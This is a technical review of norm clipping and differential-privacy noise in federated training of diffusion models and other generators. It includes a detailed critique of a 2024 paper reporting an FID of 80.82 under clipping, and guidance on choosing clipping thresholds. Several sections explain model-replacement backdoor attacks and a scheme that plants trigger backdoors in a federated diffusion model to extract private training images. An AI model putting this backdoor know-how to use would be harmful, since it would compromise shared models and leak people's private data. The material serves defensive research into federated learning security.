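# Norm clipping and differential-privacy noise in federated training of generative models: failed convergence and lost sample quality

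## Federated training, the two defences and the measure of image quality

Federated learning trains a shared machine-learning model on data that stay with the clients that hold them, such as phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the change in the model's weights to a central server, which averages these changes into the shared model. A malicious client can send a harmful change, and the server cannot check it against data it never sees. Two common defences are to shrink any change that is too large, which is called norm clipping, and to add random noise to the result. The same two steps underlie differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a trained model reveals about the people behind its data. Both steps also alter what the model learns from honest clients, which can badly degrade image generators.

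### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. At the start of a round the server picks a random group of clients, the cohort, and sends them the current global weights w. Each client then runs ordinary stochastic gradient descent on its own data: many small steps, each of which lowers the error on a handful of examples. It ends with its own weights w_k and returns them, or, what amounts to the same, returns the client update Δ_k = w_k − w. The server takes an average in which each client counts in proportion to its number of training examples. If all n clients in the cohort hold equally much data, the new global model is

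w_new = w + (Δ_1 + … + Δ_n) / n

Clients train for many steps between rounds because communication is the bottleneck. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with averaging after every gradient step. A client update is therefore usually the sum of many steps and can have a large norm.

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks can easily produce a useless model. The same paper tested this with two digit classifiers, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was much worse than either classifier when they started from different random weights, but it beat both on the full training set when they started from the same weights. Federated averaging tends to work because every client starts each round from the same weights. It is less reliable on non-IID data, where client datasets differ in distribution and each client's training may move the weights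 in a different direction.

Image generators can learn under this scheme. In *Training Diffusion Models with Federated Learning*, De Goede, Cox and Decouchant (2024) trained a diffusion model with a few well-equipped clients, all of which took part in every round. With up to ten clients and evenly distributed data, image quality stayed comparable to that of centralised training. They used neither clipping nor noise, so if a similar run with these defences fails, federated averaging alone is unlikely to be the cause.

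### How one client can replace the average

A plain average puts no limit on the size of what a client sends. Suppose one client wants the global model to become w*, a version with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present in the input. It multiplies its update by n and sends n(w* − w). The server computes

w_new = w + (1/n) · n(w* − w) + (1/n) · (sum of the other updates)

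w_new = w* + (1/n) · (sum of the other updates)

Late in training the honest updates are small, so the new global model is almost exactly w*. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) called this attack "model replacement" and measured its effect on an image classifier and a word predictor. One malicious client in one round was enough for 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction system with 80,000 participants, 8 malicious participants were enough for 50% backdoor accuracy, while attackers who could only corrupt training data needed 400.

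The server may be unable to look for the oversized update, because many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in deployed systems. The calculation shows that the attack is vulnerable because it needs an update about n times longer than the change the attacker wants to make.

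### Norm clipping, noise and weak differential privacy

Norm clipping goes after that length. The server picks a threshold C and replaces each client update by

clip(Δ) = Δ · min(1, C / ‖Δ‖)

where ‖Δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With C = 2, an update of length 1.5 passes unchanged and an update of length 8 shrinks to a quarter of its size. The direction stays the same. No client can now move the average by more than C/n. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, used cohorts of 30 clients, and one of the thresholds they tried was 3, so each client could shift the global weights by at most 0.1 per round.

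The formula takes no account of intent. An honest client with a long update loses the same fraction of it as an attacker would.

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, built the differentially private version of federated averaging on this formula. They also suggest a variant that clips each layer of the network separately, because different layers can have updates of very different lengths. With an equal split across m layers, each layer gets the threshold C/√m, which keeps the length of the whole update at or below C.

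For the second defence the server adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the clipped updates before it divides by n:

w_new = w + (1/n) · (clip(Δ_1) + … + clip(Δ_n) + noise)

Each weight receives an independent noise draw with mean zero and standard deviation zC, where z is the noise multiplier. *DP-LAC* (Mehmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a recent method for adjusting C during training, gives the rule in this form. Dividing by n reduces the standard deviation of the noise on each weight of the global model to zC/n. In the language-model experiments of McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, for example, the best private model used a threshold of 15, about 5,000 clients per round and noise with standard deviation 0.003 on each weight of the average. If clients are weighted equally, z = 1, since 1 × 15 / 5,000 = 0.003.

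Anyone who copies these settings from a paper should check whether the noise is added to the average of the updates or to their sum. A standard deviation of 0.003 on the average corresponds to 15 on the sum, and confusing the two changes the noise by a factor of n, the cohort size. The clipping formula in Sun and colleagues' paper sums the clipped updates without dividing by n, although their description of ordinary aggregation does divide. Implementing the formula as printed makes the steps n times too large.

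Sun and colleagues aimed to weaken the backdoor, not to protect privacy. They clipped update norms at 5, added just enough noise to weaken the backdoor, and called this "weak" differential privacy (DP). They give the noise level as 0.025, but the text calls it a variance and a figure labels it σ, the usual symbol for a standard deviation. If 0.025 is the variance, the noise is about six times as large as if it is the standard deviation. Weak DP uses the same mechanism as real differential privacy and still loses some quality, but its noise is too small for a useful privacy guarantee.

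### What epsilon and delta promise

Differential privacy compares two training runs. The datasets are identical except that one of them lacks a single unit of data, say one person's photographs. Training is random, so each run could end in many different models. The guarantee covers every possible set S of final models:

Pr(model in S, with the unit) ≤ e^ε · Pr(model in S, without the unit) + δ

The guarantee must also hold with the two datasets swapped. Epsilon limits the factor by which one unit's data can raise the probability of any result. The limit is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 22,000 at ε = 10. Delta is a small allowance for cases in which this limit fails.

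*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that practitioners regard values of ε below ten as reasonable and values below one as strong, and that they usually set δ below one divided by the number of units in the dataset. At ε = 10, ignoring δ, one unit's data can change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of up to about 22,000. This bound covers the worst case, in which an attacker may know every other record in the dataset. Real attackers usually know far less, so the protection may be stronger in practice than the factor suggests. The paper recommends testing a system against actual attacks as well as quoting its ε.

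Three quantities determine ε for a given δ: the noise multiplier z, the share of clients that the server samples per round and the number of rounds. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues report that with a million users, 1,000 of them sampled per round and z = 1, ε is 1.28 after 1,000 rounds and 2.44 after 100,000. Tripling z lowers the 1,000-round value from 1.28 to 0.48. Sampling 10,000 users per round at z = 1 raises it from 1.28 to 3.06, because each user takes part ten times as often. There is no benefit from random sampling when every client joins every round, as in the experiments of de Goede and colleagues.

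The noise scales with the clipping threshold C, so halving C halves the noise without changing ε. But a lower threshold also clips more from honest updates.

The meaning of a stated ε depends on the unit of protection. The two datasets being compared differ in one training example under record-level protection, and in everything one client holds under client-level protection, which the literature mostly calls user-level. Client-level protection is far stronger, because a phone user may contribute thousands of typed words or hundreds of pictures of the same face, and a guarantee for any one of them gives little protection to the whole collection. A record-level guarantee can be converted into a client-level one, but McMahan, Ramage and colleagues found that this increases ε too much. They clip whole client updates instead, and *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*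 (2019) does the same for generative models.

If each client is a hospital, client-level protection hides the participation of the entire hospital, which is more than most patients need and very hard to achieve. Ponomareva and colleagues say that methods such as private fine-tuning of language models need tens of thousands of units or more, and note how hard it would be to find that many hospitals. With ten hospitals, the usual rule for δ requires only a value below 0.1, which is too weak to give useful protection. A federation of institutions will therefore normally need record-level protection, which requires a different kind of clipping, applied within each client's training.

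### Three operations that share the name clipping

All three operations shorten a vector to a maximum length, and papers often call each of them simply "gradient clipping" or "norm clipping".

| Operation | Vector it shortens | When it acts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping of client updates | The whole change from one client's local training | Once per client per round, before the server averages | Limit one client's influence |
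| Per-example clipping | The gradient of one training example | At every training step, before averaging over the batch | Limit one record's influence |
| Minibatch gradient clipping | The average gradient of a batch | At every training step, after averaging | Prevent an occasional huge step |

Per-example clipping is part of DP-SGD, the private form of stochastic gradient descent that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. At each step the algorithm computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch, clips each one to length C, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to their sum and divides by the batch size. This is the server's formula with examples in place of clients. Computing separate gradients takes more time and memory. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) reports that even an efficient implementation runs about 1.5 times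 slower than ordinary training.

Minibatch clipping is meant to stabilise training and provides neither privacy nor a defence against poisoning. One unusual example can dominate the average before it is clipped, and a malicious client controls its own training, so it can switch the clipping off. Abadi and colleagues remark that clipping after averaging usually suffices for purposes such as stability.

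Diffusion models train well with this kind of clipping. *Instella-T2I* (2025) uses a maximum of 1.0 for all its generative models, and *VIVAT* (2025) does the same for a diffusion transformer with 2 billion parameters. *i1* (2026), *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) and *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) also use a threshold of 1. These examples do not by themselves establish that 1 is a safe value for diffusion models in general, or that C = 1 is safe on the server.

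By a rough calculation, a single training step can change a diffusion model's weights by more than a server clipping threshold of 1. The original diffusion network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 35.7 million parameters, according to *An Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Training Clean Diffusion Models from Corrupted Observations* (2024). Most diffusion models train with Adam or a related optimiser, which divides each gradient entry by a running estimate of its size. A freshly started Adam therefore moves almost every weight by the full learning rate in its first step, however small the gradient is. At a learning rate of 0.0002, which *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* uses on CIFAR-10, that step has length 0.0002 × √35,700,000, or about 1.2. The client still has hundreds of steps to take after that.

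The same property of Adam helps explain why minibatch clipping does so little harm. If clipping shortens every gradient by the same factor, Adam divides that factor out and the step hardly changes. A server that simply averages client updates makes no such correction, so whatever it clips from them is lost for that round.

### Diffusion models, GANs and variational autoencoders

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), training takes a real image x_0, picks a random timestep t between 1 and 1,000, and mixes in Gaussian noise e according to a fixed schedule: x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · e, where a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. The network receives x_t and t and predicts e, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes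 a little at each of 1,000 steps. Training uses one network and one regression loss, and it is stable by the standards of the field. Many newer systems run the whole process on a compressed version of the image to save computation.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that compete. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator tries to tell these from real ones. Each network's progress changes the other's task, so training does not minimise a single loss, and gradient descent may fail to converge. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) found that on two of their four image datasets, every run of a common GAN diverged when both networks shared one learning rate, while separate rates kept training stable. GANs are also prone to mode collapse, in which the generator repeats a few convincing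 images and loses the variety of the real data.

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, has an encoder that compresses each image into a short random code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. Its loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. After training, decoding a code drawn from that distribution produces a new image. The encoder and decoder minimise the same loss, so training is more stable than for a GAN, though the images tend to be blurrier. Ho and colleagues note that diffusion models are similar, with the noising process acting as an encoder that has no parameters to learn. VAEs now often compress images for diffusion models. *Should We Skip Diffusion?* uses a ready-made VAE that reduces each side of an image by a factor of 8.

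### Fréchet Inception Distance

To judge such models, researchers mostly rely on the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel and colleagues introduced in the same paper. The procedure feeds real and generated images, typically 50,000 of the latter, through Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs. It ignores the classifier's verdicts and records the activations of the last pooling layer, 2,048 numbers per image that describe visual content. For the real images it computes the mean m_r and covariance matrix C_r of these numbers, and for the generated ones m_g and C_g. Then

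FID = ‖m_r − m_g‖² + Tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^(1/2))

where Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. (The covariance matrices have nothing to do with the clipping threshold C.) Lower is better, and identical statistics give zero.

The formula is easier to follow with one feature instead of 2,048. Suppose the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated data have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The first term is (0 − 1)² = 1. The second is 1 + 0.25 − 2 × √(1 × 0.25) = 0.25, which is the squared difference of the standard deviations. The FID is the sum, 1.25. Most of it comes from the generator having the wrong mean, and the rest from too little variety. If the generator had the right mean but produced the same image every time, its standard deviation would be 0 and the FID would be 1, so collapse also raises the score.

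Heusel and colleagues tested the measure by adding noise, blur, black rectangles and other distortions to photographs of faces, and the FID rose steadily with the damage. The best scores have since fallen. Their own GANs scored 24.8 at best on CIFAR-10. Ho and colleagues reached 3.17 on the same images in 2020, and *Jumping up and down* (2026) reports 2.07 for its own model and 1.97 for EDM, an established one. *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026) acknowledges that FID has known flaws but still calls it one of the better metrics available. Small differences between papers can come from the protocol alone. For example, the model of Ho and colleagues scores 3.17 against the training images but 5.24 against the test images. A difference of that size could not explain the gap in a 2024 experiment with a federated diffusion model, which reached an FID of 6.24 without norm clipping and 80.82 with it.

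## The reported failure of a federated diffusion model under norm clipping

Both figures come from *DataStealing*, which Gan, Miao and Yang presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024. The paper mainly describes an attack in which one malicious client plants up to 1,000 backdoors in a federated diffusion model, one for each private image it wants to steal. Anyone who knows the triggers can later make the released model reproduce those images. Gan and colleagues tested the attack against several defences but left out norm clipping and noise because, they said, both spoil the training of diffusion models. Their only supporting measurement is the comparison of 80.82 with 6.24.

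### What the authors claim

The claim appears in four places, and its strength varies. In the main text, Gan and colleagues write that clipping and noise "will undermine the training of diffusion models". They add in a later discussion that these methods could disrupt the attack but would reduce image quality. In Appendix E, they write that the model collapses or fails to converge. Appendix F, on limitations, has a slightly more cautious version, that the two methods "can easily lead to" such failures. It also contains the two FIDs, for models pre-trained with and without norm clipping.

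Collapse and non-convergence are different problems. A model that has not converged may only need more training rounds or a higher clipping threshold, while a collapsed model produces unusable images or nearly the same image every time. The paper does not distinguish between the two problems or state whether clipping or noise causes each one.

### The training run

The clipping result in Appendix F is almost certainly about CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The appendix does not name the dataset, but the FID of 6.24 matches the score Gan and colleagues list elsewhere for their CIFAR-10 starting model. Their other two starting models scored 6.00 on CelebA (faces) and 9.84 on LSUN Bedroom.

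The model is a DDPM, the type of diffusion model that Ho and colleagues introduced. Five simulated clients pre-trained it for 2,000 rounds. In the later attack experiments, each client processed 10,000 images per round in batches of 128, or about 78 optimiser steps. If pre-training used the same workload, each client took about 156,000 steps in total.

The client datasets were probably non-IID. The paper's main experiments divided the images using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.7, a standard way to produce uneven splits. The smallest client received 5,744 images and the largest 15,620. The paper does not state outright that pre-training used this split, and some attacks used evenly distributed data.

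The FID calculation used 50,000 images generated with DDIM, a faster sampling method that here needed 50 denoising steps instead of 1,000. The faster sampling may partly explain why the unclipped model scored 6.24 when Ho and colleagues had reached 3.17. It should have little effect on the comparison with the clipped model, as long as both models were sampled in the same way.

Ordinary averaging often fails to train diffusion models stably when client data differ, according to *Diffusion Federated Dataset* (2025), but it produced a good model in the unclipped run. Clipping is therefore the likely cause of the 80.82, provided nothing else changed between the two runs.

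### Missing details

Gan and colleagues do not report the clipping threshold C, which makes the result very hard to use. If C is so large that no update exceeds it, clipping does nothing and the FID should be about 6.24. If C is close to zero, the model barely moves from its random starting weights and generates noise. Thresholds in between give intermediate results, and the reported FID of 80.82 came from an unknown one. They also give no results for other thresholds, so it is impossible to tell whether a moderately higher C would have fixed the problem.

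The paper does not define "norm clipping" either. The term could mean clipping minibatch gradients inside each client, but diffusion models routinely train well with that. The paper also cites Sun and colleagues, who clip whole client updates, when it describes this family of defences, so the term probably refers to clipping client updates.

Another experiment in the paper suggests a possible reason for the failure. In one of the rival attacks, the malicious client keeps its weights within a fixed distance of the global model to get past defences that check the length of updates. The researchers found the distance used for classifiers too small to attack a diffusion model, and set it to 8. If they also took their clipping threshold from the classifier literature, where Sun and colleagues, for example, clipped at 3 and 5, it may have been too small for the same reason. This is a guess, and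 planting backdoors is a different task from learning from honest data.

The paper has no training curve for the clipped model, so it is unclear whether the FID of 80.82 was still falling at round 2,000. If it was, clipping had slowed training and more rounds might have helped, but they probably would not have if the score had been flat for the last 1,000 rounds. The wording suggests, but does not make explicit, that the clipped run lasted the full 2,000 rounds.

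The paper claims that noise ruins training, but it reports no FID, noise level or description of a run with noise. The claim may well be right, especially with only five clients to average over.

There is also only one clipped run. The paper repeats its own attack with two more random seeds, each with a new division of the data, and the largest standard deviation of the FID on CIFAR-10 is 7.69. The FID gap between the clipped and unclipped models is 74.58, almost ten times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, clipped runs that start from random weights could vary more than attacks on a finished model.

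Diffusion training usually maintains a second set of weights, an exponential moving average (EMA) of the main weights that smooths out their fluctuations. Practitioners normally generate images from the EMA weights because the results are better. Each client in this experiment uploaded both sets, but the paper does not specify whether the server clipped both or which set produced the images used to compute the FID.

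The choice between the main weights and the EMA copy could change the FID considerably. If the server clips the main weights but averages the EMA copies without clipping, each client's EMA copy has moved towards weights that the client reached before clipping and that the global model never reaches. If the server instead clips each copy separately at the same threshold, clipping may remove less of the EMA copy's update, since that copy usually moves less in a round.

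Gan and colleagues have released their code. Anyone relying on the 80.82 figure would need to check the code for the clipping threshold C and the treatment of the EMA copy. Ideally, they would also rerun the experiment with several values of C.

### How bad is an FID of 80.82?

Some much worse models in the same paper help put the number in context. The scores below are all for CIFAR-10, and the attacked models come from the experiments with unevenly distributed data.

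| Model | FID |
|---|---|
| Trained without clipping, no attack | 6.24 |
| After the authors' own attack, with plain averaging | 12.93 |
| After model replacement, with a filter called Multi-metrics | 70.98 |
| Trained with norm clipping, no attack | 80.82 |
| After substitution of harmful layers, with a filter called Krum | 132.02 |
| After model replacement, with a filter called FoolsGold | 459.64 |

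The last model is unusable. Model replacement also made the model unusable under FoolsGold on evenly distributed data and on the other two datasets. The FID in all these runs was between about 405 and 462.

The clipped model's FID is only about a sixth of the way from the unclipped model's 6.24 to the failed model's 459.64. FID is a squared distance, so comparing square roots is arguably fairer. These are 2.5 for the unclipped model, 9.0 for the clipped one and 21.4 for the failed one. On that scale, the clipped model is about a third of the way.

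The attacked models were good before the attack, but the clipped model presumably started from random weights, which generate only noise. It must therefore have learned a fair amount to reach 80.82. It looks like a badly trained model, so "non-convergence" describes it better than "collapse".

Gan and colleagues use the word "collapse" more loosely, applying it to the layer-substitution result of 132.02 and to a CelebA run for which they give no FID. The 80.82 result might also count as a collapse by that usage. Sample images would help to settle this, because blurry but varied pictures can have a similar FID to sharp but repetitive ones, but the paper shows no images from the clipped model.

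A score of 80.82 is still unacceptable. The GANs of Heusel and colleagues scored 24.8 on the same dataset in 2017, and few people would want to use a generator that scores more than three times worse.

### The trade-off that the paper does not measure

To judge whether clipping is worth the loss in image quality, one must measure both image quality and the attack's success at each threshold. Gan and colleagues report image quality at only one threshold, whose value is unknown, and do not report the attack's success under clipping. Their robustness tables cover plain averaging and five defences that filter or reweight client updates, mostly by comparing the updates with one another.

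This is a serious gap because the paper expects clipping and noise to stop its attack. The malicious client adjusts its behaviour to a signal it reads from each new global model, and the paper concedes that either defence can make this signal useless. The attack's strong results therefore come from tests against a set of defences that excludes two that would probably work. Excluding them is reasonable if no one could train a diffusion model with them, but a single FID is not enough to establish this.

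The clipping measurement also comes from a different stage of training than the attack experiments. The clipped model was trained from scratch, whereas the attack experiments started from the finished model and continued for 300 rounds on CIFAR-10. Honest clients' updates are small late in training, so a threshold that severely hinders the first 500 rounds could be harmless in the last 300, and a server could turn on clipping only then. The paper does not report a test of this.

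Their results with plain averaging suggest that the test would have been worthwhile. They measure theft by the mean squared error between a private image and the image that its trigger produces. They consider backdoors almost ineffective when this error is above 0.1. When a malicious client trained on backdoor data without enlarging its update, the error fell only to 0.1226 after 300 rounds, so the client had stolen almost nothing. Enlarging the update fivefold reduced the error to 0.0069, and the theft succeeded.

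A threshold near the length of a typical honest update would undo most of that enlargement and leave many honest updates nearly intact. It might therefore have stopped this attack with a modest loss of quality, or it might only have delayed it, since the paper's attack failed against one of the filters after 300 rounds but succeeded when extended to 1,500.

A server operator who compared the models by FID alone would choose the one that reproduces 1,000 private images on demand. That model, which leaked the images to the paper's own attack, scored 12.93, much better than the 80.82 of the clipped model that nobody had attacked.

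### Later work

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the 80.82 result or a sweep over clipping thresholds for a federated diffusion model. The closest test of clipping alone is in *DPD-fVAE* (2022), which trained a federated variational autoencoder. With updates clipped at 0.2, the model produced much clearer samples when clients shared only part of the network, which reduces the norm of their updates, than when they shared all of it.

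Most research on federated diffusion models has tried to avoid the problem. In *Personalized Federated Training of Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees*, Patel, Zhang and Wang (2025) wrote that no one had yet applied differentially private training to such models effectively. They mention a partial exception by Sattarov and colleagues, who used DP-SGD to train federated diffusion models, but on tabular data. In Patel, Zhang and Wang's method, clients send noisy versions of their images to the server, which trains the shared model on them, so there are no client updates to clip. They compare this method with training on pooled data and with separate training by each client, neither of which involves norm clipping.

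*Personalized Federated Training of Latent Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees* (2026) reports that existing private methods often produce poor images for the privacy they provide, and that the noise does more damage as the representation of each image gets larger. This agrees with Gan and colleagues' general description of noise, though adding noise to image representations is a different mechanism from adding it to client updates.

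## Setting the clipping threshold: slow training and a shifted optimum

No single value of C is safe for every model, because the length of an honest update depends on the network, the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of local steps. If C is far below that length, training may become very slow or converge to the wrong model. Running more rounds helps if training is slow, but not if it is converging to the wrong model.

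### Measuring honest updates first

Before choosing C, the server operator should train once without clipping or noise and record the norms of the updates. This run should use only trusted clients, or simulate clients with public data. It should match the planned run in optimiser, learning rate, number of local steps and how unevenly the data are divided. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* that the updates of image classifiers had more similar norms when the data were evenly distributed, so a trial on an even split can make a threshold look safer than it is.

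For every round, the record should include the length of each update, of each layer's part of it, and of the average update. Saving the first and last weights also helps, because the distance between them gives a minimum number of rounds for any C.

Zhang and colleagues set C to half the mean update length, taken over all clients and rounds of an unclipped run. Mehmood and colleagues report that researchers often use a percentile instead, such as the 95th. Either way, a single number for the whole run can obscure large changes in update length during training. Suppose updates have length 20 in the first 100 rounds and length 2 in the next 900. The mean is 3.8, so the threshold is 1.9, which shortens each late update by 5% and each early one by more than 90%.

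The recorded lengths also limit how far clipping can shift the average. Shortening an update of length 10 to C = 4 removes a piece of length 6. The average therefore moves by at most the total length removed, divided by the number of clients:

shift ≤ (1/n) · (sum over clients of max(0, ‖Δ_i‖ − C))

With five updates of lengths 2, 2, 3, 3 and 10 and C = 4, clipping shifts the average update by at most 6/5 = 1.2. That could be a serious distortion if the average update has length 1.5. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) proves a slightly looser version of this limit. The operator can compute the limit for several values of C from a single trial run.

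If the final model needs a privacy guarantee, the update lengths count as private data too. According to a result cited by Mehmood and colleagues, tuning settings on private data can triple ε. Tuning on public or simulated data avoids this increase.

### The speed limit

Many servers multiply the average update by a server learning rate s, which is 1 in plain federated averaging:

w_new = w + s · (clip(Δ_1) + … + clip(Δ_n)) / n

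Clipping limits each update to length C, so the average update is also no longer than C, and the model moves at most sC per round. Suppose the weights must move 400 units and s = 1. Training takes at least 50 rounds with updates of length 8, and at least 800 if those updates are clipped to 0.5.

These minimums assume that all updates point straight at the goal. In practice, each client's update also contains movement that other clients don't share, which mostly cancels in the average. If only 2 of the 8 units are shared progress, the unclipped run needs 200 rounds. Clipping to 0.5 divides the shared part by 16 too, leaving 0.125 units per round, so the clipped run needs 3,200 rounds.

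By a rough calculation, this limit alone could explain the failure that Gan and colleagues reported only if C was below 0.06. Their run lasted 2,000 rounds, so with s = 1 the model could move at most 2,000C. A typical CIFAR-10 diffusion model has 35.7 million weights. If each had to change by about 0.02, which is only a guess, the model would have to move 0.02 × √35,700,000, or about 120. At a threshold of 3 or 5, training could still have been too slow, but only if the clients' updates mostly cancelled each other out.

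A larger s restores the speed when clipping shortens all honest updates by roughly the same factor. In the example, s = 16 makes up for clipping updates from 8 to 0.5. But one attacker's largest possible influence is sC/n, so it also grows by a factor of 16. With five clients, it rises from 0.1 to 1.6, the same as with C = 8 and s = 1. Any noise the server adds grows by the same factor of 16.

A large s can also destabilise the end of training. Once honest updates are shorter than C, clipping no longer changes them, but the server still multiplies them by 16, so an average update of length 0.3 becomes a step of length 4.8. The operator should therefore lower s as clipping becomes less frequent.

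For gradient descent on a single loss, lost time is the only cost of clipping, because a shorter gradient still points in the same direction. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, proved that after T steps with exact gradients and step size η, the average gradient length is at most of the order

√(F_0 / (ηT)) + F_0 / (ηTC)

where F_0 is the initial loss minus the lowest possible loss. Only the second term depends on C, and it shrinks faster than the first as T grows. The theorem assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, and it limits the step size. It does not carry over to a federation, where the server averages many gradients after clipping each one by a different factor.

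### How clipping moves the optimum

Suppose three clients train a model with one weight, x. Their losses are ½x², ½x² and ½(x − 9)², so the first two are lowest at x = 0 and the third at x = 9. The gradients x, x and x − 9 add up to zero at x = 3, the joint optimum.

Clipping each gradient at 1 changes the gradients at x = 3 from 3, 3 and −6 to 1, 1 and −1. Their sum is positive, so gradient descent lowers x until it reaches 0.5, where the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. Training settles there and doesn't return to 3. More rounds or a larger s won't help, because the average that s multiplies is zero.

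In this example, training settles at x = C/2 for any threshold C up to 6. It reaches the joint optimum, x = 3, only once C reaches 6, the length of the third client's gradient at that point. The joint optimum is the mean of the three clients' preferred values. As C approaches zero, the result approaches their median, 0, so strong clipping moves the result closer to the value most clients prefer.

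If the clients are training an image generator, the third client might be the only one with night photographs. The shared model initially reproduces these images badly, so this client may well send the largest updates and lose the most to clipping. The finished generator would then make too few night scenes, or make them poorly. Koloskova and colleagues cite evidence from privately trained classifiers that under-represented classes have larger gradients. This plausibly extends to generators and whole client updates, but that is an extrapolation. Diffusion models may add to the imbalance because their gradients differ in size between timesteps.

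Clipping can also stop training. Islamov, Horváth and colleagues (2025), in *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates*, restate an example with two clients whose losses are lowest at x = 3 and x = −3, giving a joint optimum of 0. With gradients clipped at 1, the clients' gradients cancel anywhere between −2 and 2, so a model that starts at 2 stays there. Khirirat, Horváth and colleagues (2023), in *Clip21*, construct a case in which the loss and the gradient can be arbitrarily large at the point where training stalls.

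Clipping is not the only source of bias. Many local steps can move the result even without it, because each client gets close to its own optimum before the server averages. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three clients whose joint optimum is 0:

| | One local step per round | Local training to convergence |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0 | 1.44 |
| Clipping at 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

With full local training, clipping more than halves the error, because it restrains a client whose own optimum is far away. Local training can cause bias even without clipping. *Faster to the Wrong Answer* (Wang, 2026) calculates the smallest worst-case bias it must cause for a given gain in speed, for quadratic losses. An operator can therefore isolate the effect of clipping by comparing a clipped federated run with an unclipped one, rather than with centralised training, which lacks the bias from local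 training.

### What the convergence proofs assume

Zhang and colleagues analysed federated averaging with clipped client updates, many local steps and random selection of clients. Their theorem limits the squared length of the joint gradient, averaged over the rounds. The limit is the sum of the usual error of federated averaging, a term for privacy noise and several terms for clipping. The main clipping term is

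4G² × average of (|a_i − b_i| + |b_i − b|)

Here a_i = min(1, C/‖Δ_i‖) is the fraction of client i's update that remains after clipping, b_i is the same fraction for the client's expected update, and b is the average of b_i over all clients. G is the maximum length of any gradient.

The first difference comes from randomness in each client's training and disappears if clients use all their data at every step. The second remains even then, because it measures how unequally clipping treats the clients. In the example with preferred values 0, 0 and 9, clipping at 1 when x = 3 keeps 1/3 of each majority client's gradient but only 1/6 of the minority client's, so the minority client counts half as much as each of the others. If all updates had the same length, clipping would treat the clients equally and this part of the bias would vanish, leaving only the loss of speed.

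Their experiments with classifiers fit this explanation. With C at half the mean update length and evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, accuracy fell by 4.83 percentage points for the older AlexNet but by only 0.53 for the deeper ResNet-18. With uneven data, the drops were 7.30 and 1.55 points. ResNet-18's updates were more similar in length. Diffusion models usually share its convolutions and shortcut connections, so they might also tolerate moderate clipping, but the experiments did not include image generators.

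The theorem assumes that gradients change smoothly and never exceed length G, that their random variation is limited, and that no client's gradient differs from the joint gradient by more than a fixed amount. Khirirat and colleagues object that even simple quadratic losses do not satisfy the limits on gradient size and client differences, and that it is unclear why anyone would clip gradients that already have a maximum length. If C is at least G times the local learning rate times the number of local steps, no update can exceed C, and the clipping terms are zero.

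*Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that convergence proofs often leave out clipping or assume that it never happens. Proofs that do so give no support for a low threshold. The paper's own bound allows any number of local steps and participating clients, and it includes a separate clipping error that remains no matter how many rounds are run.

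Koloskova and colleagues show how large this kind of error can be. When gradients are random with variance at most σ², clipped gradient descent reaches a gradient length of the order of the smaller of σ and σ²/C. They also prove that no better general guarantee is possible with a fixed C, however small the steps. They do not assume a maximum gradient length or a symmetric distribution.

The result applies by analogy to clients that each send one exact gradient, with σ measuring how much the clients differ. In the example with preferred values 0, 0 and 9, σ is √18, or about 4.2. With C = 1, the predicted error is on the order of 4.2. Training settles at x = 0.5, where the joint gradient has length 2.5. Raising C reduces the predicted error only once C is larger than σ.

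Shortening the updates can remove the bias without raising C. If each client in that example takes one step with learning rate 0.1, the updates at the joint optimum have lengths 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, so a server that clips at 1 leaves them unchanged. Zhang and colleagues prove that for linear regression, a suitable local learning rate and number of steps exist for every fixed C. Shorter updates slow training, however, and they give an attacker who still sends updates of length C more influence relative to the honest clients.

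*First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL* (Shulgin, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2025) cites another of Zhang and colleagues' claims as proof that clipping prevents convergence. That claim is about clipping the model's weights, so it does not show that clipping updates can prevent convergence, though the examples above do.

### Error feedback

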